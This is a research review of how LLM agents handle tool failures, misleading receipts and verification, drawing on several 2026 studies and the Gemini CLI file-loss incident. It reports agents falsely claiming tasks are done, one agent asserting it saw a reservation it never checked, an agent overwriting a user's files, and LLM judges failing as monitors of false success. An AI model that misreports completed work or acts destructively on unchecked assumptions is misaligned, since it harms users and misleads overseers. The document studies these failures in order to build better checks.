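| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The scaffold prevents the model from writing the call again | 8% | 42% |
| The call and the error disappear from the record | 80% | 33% |

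The last row casts doubt on the paper's title. When the scaffold deleted all trace of the failure, the model was back in the same situation and usually made the same mistake, because it always chose the most probable token. Keeping the call and its error message, which is the standard record of a failure, reduced repeats from 80% to 31% for mistakes the agent really made. A description of the failure without the exact call may work even better.

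Fewer repeats did not lead to more completed tasks. The model often wrote prose when it should have called a tool, and changing the record of failures would not fix that. Even the improvement from the instruction amounts to only four of the 24 tasks.

Within SmolLM2, the only family tested at more than one size, planted failures affected the larger models less. But all the models Gumaan tested were much smaller than those that run today's agents. Extending the trend across the six models suggests the effect would disappear at around 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the 38 billion figure.

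## When the tool's reply and the world disagree

An agent that sends an email or changes a database row usually has only the tool's reply as evidence of what happened. The reply is right most of the time, so an agent that relies on it behaves just like one that keeps track of the world. To tell the two apart, researchers have to create cases where the reply doesn't match what happened.

### How a reply can mislead

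*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes several ways that ordinary online services create such disagreements. A request can time out after the server has completed it, so the agent gets an error for an action that worked. A change can take a while to become visible, so an agent that checks too soon sees the old data. An operation with several parts can complete only some of them and still return a success code.

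Timeouts are especially difficult. If an agent's payment request times out, the agent should send it again if the payment failed, but not if it went through. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses the problem as

O(paid) = O(not paid),

where O is the reply the agent sees. If the replies are the same and no action is safe in both cases, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice, although a better model may guess better. The tool itself has to change. It can let the agent look up whether the payment went through, or it can make a second request harmless. Services often do the latter with an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeat.

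### Freezing an agent in the middle of a task

In other cases, the agent could discover that its record is wrong if it checked. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, created such cases by pausing agents in the middle of a task. They saved the record and the world state separately, changed one or the other, restored both, and let a model continue. By restoring the same moment repeatedly, they could compare runs that differed at the start only in that change.

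To check that this worked, they restored 220 other moments five times each and had a script take the same actions every time. Every copy ended in the same state as an uninterrupted run. In the experiments, they scored the final state of the world, not the model's description of it.

An agent made the changes studied in these experiments, but in most runs a different model then took over. Only GPT-5.5, in the second experiment, continued from its own work.

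### A wrong entry that stays in place

The first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. The agent uses tools to find out which item belongs in each square and then enters it. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong item and received a receipt for it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every moment with four versions of the record. In every version, the wrong item was still in the grid when the model began.

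| Version of the record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note that identifies the mistake and gives the right item | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right item | 43.7% |

Recovery is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares (usually three) that held the right item at the end. The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points compared with the empty note, and rewriting the record lowered it by 6.4 points compared with no edit.

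Both the truthful note and the rewritten record contain the right item. A model that only copied items from its context should have done better with the rewritten record than with the unedited one, which shows the wrong item. The tested model did worse with the rewritten record, perhaps because it treated the square as finished and never went back to it.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because only 2.3 of the 6.4 points came from the square whose entry the researchers had rewritten. The other 4.1 came from squares not mentioned in the edit, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

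A follow-up experiment makes the result harder to interpret. In some runs, the researchers also corrected the grid itself, so the rewritten record was true. If rewriting does harm only because the record no longer matches the world, it should do no harm in these runs. The table shows how much rewriting changed recovery, in percentage points.

| Model | Grid still wrong | Grid corrected |
|---|---|---|
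| Claude Sonnet 5 | −5.1 | +2.2 (not reliable) |
| GPT-5.5 | −6.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −11.6 | −7.5 |

Claude Sonnet 5's results fit this prediction. For the two GPT models, most of the harm remained even when the record and the grid agreed, so something else about the rewriting must also have caused some of it.

The benefit of the truthful note is easier to explain, because the note contains an answer. Of the 15.2-point benefit, 11.6 points came from the square it named. In separate runs, a note with only the right item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, while the full note raised it by 16.5. A note that identified the mistake but didn't give the right item had no reliable effect. Programs that manage an agent's record seldom have the right answer, so they could rarely include it in a note.

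The note and the rewritten record also differed in their apparent source. The note came as a user message, while the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own action. Chen and colleagues found that some models reject a claim more readily when it comes from outside their own reasoning, so the 22-point gap between the two edits doesn't measure only the effect of a truthful record.

Still, the experiment is a good reason to be careful with compaction and other edits to an agent's history. Tidying the record doesn't undo a mistake, and the agents here did worse with the tidier record than with the untidy one.

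### A write that did or didn't happen

The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and the like, which agents operate by writing Python code. In each of 65 tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues paused GPT-5.5 just after its first successful change to an app's data, such as creating a draft email. They then set two things independently.

The experiment varied the receipt the agent saw and the state of the database. The receipt was either the app's own reply, such as "Draft created" with the draft's number, or an error message stating that the operation had not taken effect and no data had changed. The researchers restored the database to its state either before or after the write. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from every combination, which gives 260 runs per cell. The table shows how many runs completed the whole task.

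| | Write absent | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 74 (28%) | 127 (49%) |
| Failure receipt | 118 (45%) | 100 (38%) |
| Success minus failure | −44 | +27 |

The models did best when the receipt was true, which is the case in the bottom left and top right cells. A success receipt cost 44 successful runs when the write was absent and gained 27 when it was present. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of the receipt depends on the world, is

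(127 − 100) − (74 − 118) = 27 + 44 = 71 runs,

or 27 percentage points. An agent that checked the database whatever its receipt said would do equally well with either receipt, so both differences would be about zero. An agent that believed its receipts would show the pattern in the table.

Pakhomov and colleagues ran the same test on six more models. The interaction was clearly positive for five of them, ranging from 17 points for GPT-5 to 62 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o, although the GPT-5 result passed only the less strict of two statistical tests. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 2 points. That model repeated the original request in more than half of its runs in every condition, so the receipt seemed to have little effect on it.

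### Do the models just believe the receipt?

The state of the database strongly affected whether the models repeated the request, so they were not relying on the receipt alone.

| Runs that repeated the exact request | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt, write absent | 51% | 55% |
| Success receipt, write present | 16% | 5% |
| Failure receipt, write absent | 46% | 91% |
| Failure receipt, write present | 16% | 53% |

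After a false success receipt, both models repeated the request in about half of their runs. They must often have found some sign that the write was missing, perhaps when a later command failed to find the draft. Each run started with a message that earlier Python variables were gone and the model should fetch any values it needed again. This may have led the models to check the apps more than usual or rerun old code. But the message was the same in every condition, so it doesn't explain why they repeated the request so much less often when the write was present.

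Claude Sonnet 5's behavior also depended heavily on the receipt. In tasks where the write added a row to the database, the model added an identical second row in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The false receipt had a much weaker effect on GPT-5.5, which added a second row in 19% of runs, compared with 11% after the true receipt.

GPT-5.5's success rate suggests that it took the receipt into account, although the table may give the opposite impression. When the write was absent, it completed 67% of tasks after a failure receipt and 41% after a success receipt, even though it repeated the request about equally often. The count includes only exact repeats, so it would miss work redone with a slightly different command. In tasks where the write was supposed to add a row, GPT-5.5 also recreated the missing row more often after a failure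 receipt (70% of runs) than after a success receipt (54%).

The two receipts also differed in wording and detail, as well as accuracy. The failure receipt explicitly stated that no data had changed, while the success receipt was a routine confirmation. Some success receipts also contained a number the agent needed later, such as the draft number, so replacing them removed useful information as well as making the record false. These differences could account for part of the 27-run advantage when the write was present. Testing receipts with matching wording and details would show how much.

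These models use both the tool's reply and what they find in the world. They can recover from a false reply, but many runs fail because the models don't check, or check the wrong place, before they continue.

### How often this happens without help

Pakhomov and colleagues created the false receipts themselves, so their results don't show how common such receipts are. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 writes that returned a success receipt had changed the database. AppWorld's apps are simulated, though, and real services fail more often.

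The original AgentCE-Bench runs contained many more errors. The agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 tasks done, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid still held a wrong item that a receipt had confirmed. The receipts were accurate, since the tool had entered the item the agent asked for, but the agent had asked for the wrong one. Neither a perfectly reliable tool nor a check that the requested item was in the grid would have prevented these errors.

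A false success, or untrue claim of completion, can arise in either way. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how many failures were false successes in four settings. Three are customer service simulations from the tau2-bench benchmark, tested with eight model families up to the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The fourth is AppWorld, tested with older models such as GPT-4o.

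| Setting | Failed runs | False successes | How Advani counted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | Wording of the agent's last message |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | Wording of the agent's last message |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | Wording of the agent's last message |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | Status the agent reported to the system |

These figures are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. Most customer service runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes are 6% of all customer service runs. The AppWorld figure excludes runs that stopped without reporting a status, as well as two types of agent that always reported success when they finished.

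For customer service, Advani searched the agent's last message for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled", and for phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". A human check of 200 messages agreed with this method 91.5% of the time. The phrases show only that the agent said it had done something. If an agent changes a booking to the wrong flight and tells the customer it has been changed, the run fails and the message could count as a false success, although the statement is true.

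The rate is notably low in telecom, where the simulated customer can check things independently, for example on their own phone. This may stop an agent from claiming a repair that hasn't worked. Advani warns that one setting isn't enough to establish this, since telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways.

Many false successes on AppWorld did not involve a misleading receipt. Typically, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing, and then reported success. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that also acted on an unverified claim of success. It clicked on a web page, didn't take the snapshot that would have shown the result, and announced that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events for the supposedly confirmed trip. Those events could later look like independent evidence that the booking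 existed.

Language models did not work well as detectors of false successes. Advani had five models judge whether customer service agents had completed their tasks, and no combination of model and prompt scored an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The judges tended to rate a run as successful if its closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. Using it to select 10% of runs for human review would catch 72% of the false successes, although half of the selected runs would be false alarms.

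The classifier's score of 0.95 on AppWorld overstates how useful it would be as a monitor, which needs to separate false successes from real ones. The score measures how well the classifier separates false successes from failures that the agent admitted, and the agent's status report already separates those perfectly.

### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost a user's files after acting on a false assumption about its own command. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) describes the incident, based on Gupta's analysis.

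1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder, and the command failed.
2. The agent continued as if the folder existed and moved the files there one at a time.
3. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist renames the file. Every file therefore got the same name and overwrote the one before it.
4. Only the last file was left.

Because the agent was wrong about one folder, each move command renamed a file instead of moving it into the folder, as `mv report.txt archive` does when the `archive` folder is missing. The commands probably all returned success, since the renames had worked.

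AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* presents the story more cautiously, as Gupta's report of what the agent allegedly did. Neither account says whether the first command printed an error. If it did, the agent ignored evidence in its record. Otherwise, the agent had no reason to doubt the command, but it could still have listed the directory before moving anything. Gupta blames this missing check.

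### Checking after the action

The obvious remedy is to check the state of the world after acting. Mansoor and colleagues built this check into the program that runs an agent's tools. When a tool returns an unclear reply, such as a timeout, the program checks whether the intended change has happened and repeats the request only if it hasn't. Each request also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request.

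They tested it with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The table shows the results at the highest of three fault levels, where 35% of requests timed out and other faults were also common.

| Task | Success, no check | Success, with check | Repeated actions, no check | Repeated actions, with check |
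|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The last two columns give the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action it should have taken only once. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the reductions are large. The comparison also overstates how much the check would help in practice, because the researchers told the agent without the check to retry immediately and not to look at the state first. A sensible agent might have looked if it hadn't been told not to.

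The invoice task shows why measuring success isn't enough. The agent without the check nearly always ended up with a correct invoice, but in three quarters of the runs it had done some of the work twice, which would be a serious failure if the task involved payments.

A smaller experiment separated checking from retrying. Agents that retried blindly succeeded about 58% of the time, compared with about 72% for agents that checked and then retried if necessary, and about 80% for agents that checked but never retried. The difference between 72% and 80% may be due to chance, but retrying clearly didn't produce most of the benefit.

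Wang tested three families of models with tools that sometimes gave incorrect or incomplete reports. Giving the models a tool to check the final state reduced false claims at the end of a task by 27.8 percentage points. The reduction varied a lot between models, perhaps because some already checked the state without a special tool.

A check can also come before the action. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies simple programs that block an action if it would affect the wrong target and return an error the agent can recover from. Such checks could also catch mistakes caused by an agent's own earlier changes. If an agent adds three lines at the top of a file and then replaces line 40 using the old numbering, the editor will replace the wrong line and report success. Checking first that line 40 still contains the expected text would prevent this.

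### When the agent may say it is done

An agent that can check its work may not do so at the right time. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) tested this with agents that design mechanical parts by writing code. The code can run without errors and still produce a part with a hole in the wrong place. Four models made 156 attempts under each condition, and a program measured every part exactly.

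| Condition | Silent failures | Correct when the agent said it was done |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 of 156 (14%) | 64% |
| Measurements, but the agent can finish without seeing those of its final version | 14 of 156 (9%) | 68% |
| Measurements, and the agent has to see those of its final version | 5 of 156 (3%) | 96% |

A silent failure here is a part that looked valid and that the agent called finished, but that didn't meet the specification. The figures in the last column are lower than the silent failures alone would suggest because they also account for code that produced no usable part.

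The measurements were the same in the second and third conditions. They gave the part's actual dimensions but not whether these were right, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification. Without the rule, an agent could measure a part, change the code to fix a problem, and declare the new version finished without measuring it. Its own final edit had made its last measurements out of date. Rodrigues and colleagues credit the rule, not the measurements, with the improvement. The measurements may have helped somewhat too, since there were fewer silent failures in the second condition than in the first.

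The researchers also had a separate copy of the same model do the checking. Its approvals were about as reliable, but this setup produced correct parts in about 62% of attempts, compared with 78% for a single agent that had to measure its final version.

All of these checks depend on someone choosing the right thing to check. Mansoor and colleagues point out that an invoice row can exist but lack the amount, so a check that only looks for the row would pass. A check can also run too early, before a successful change is visible, and lead the agent to repeat the change. Their program therefore allows a third result, "unknown", after which it waits and checks again.
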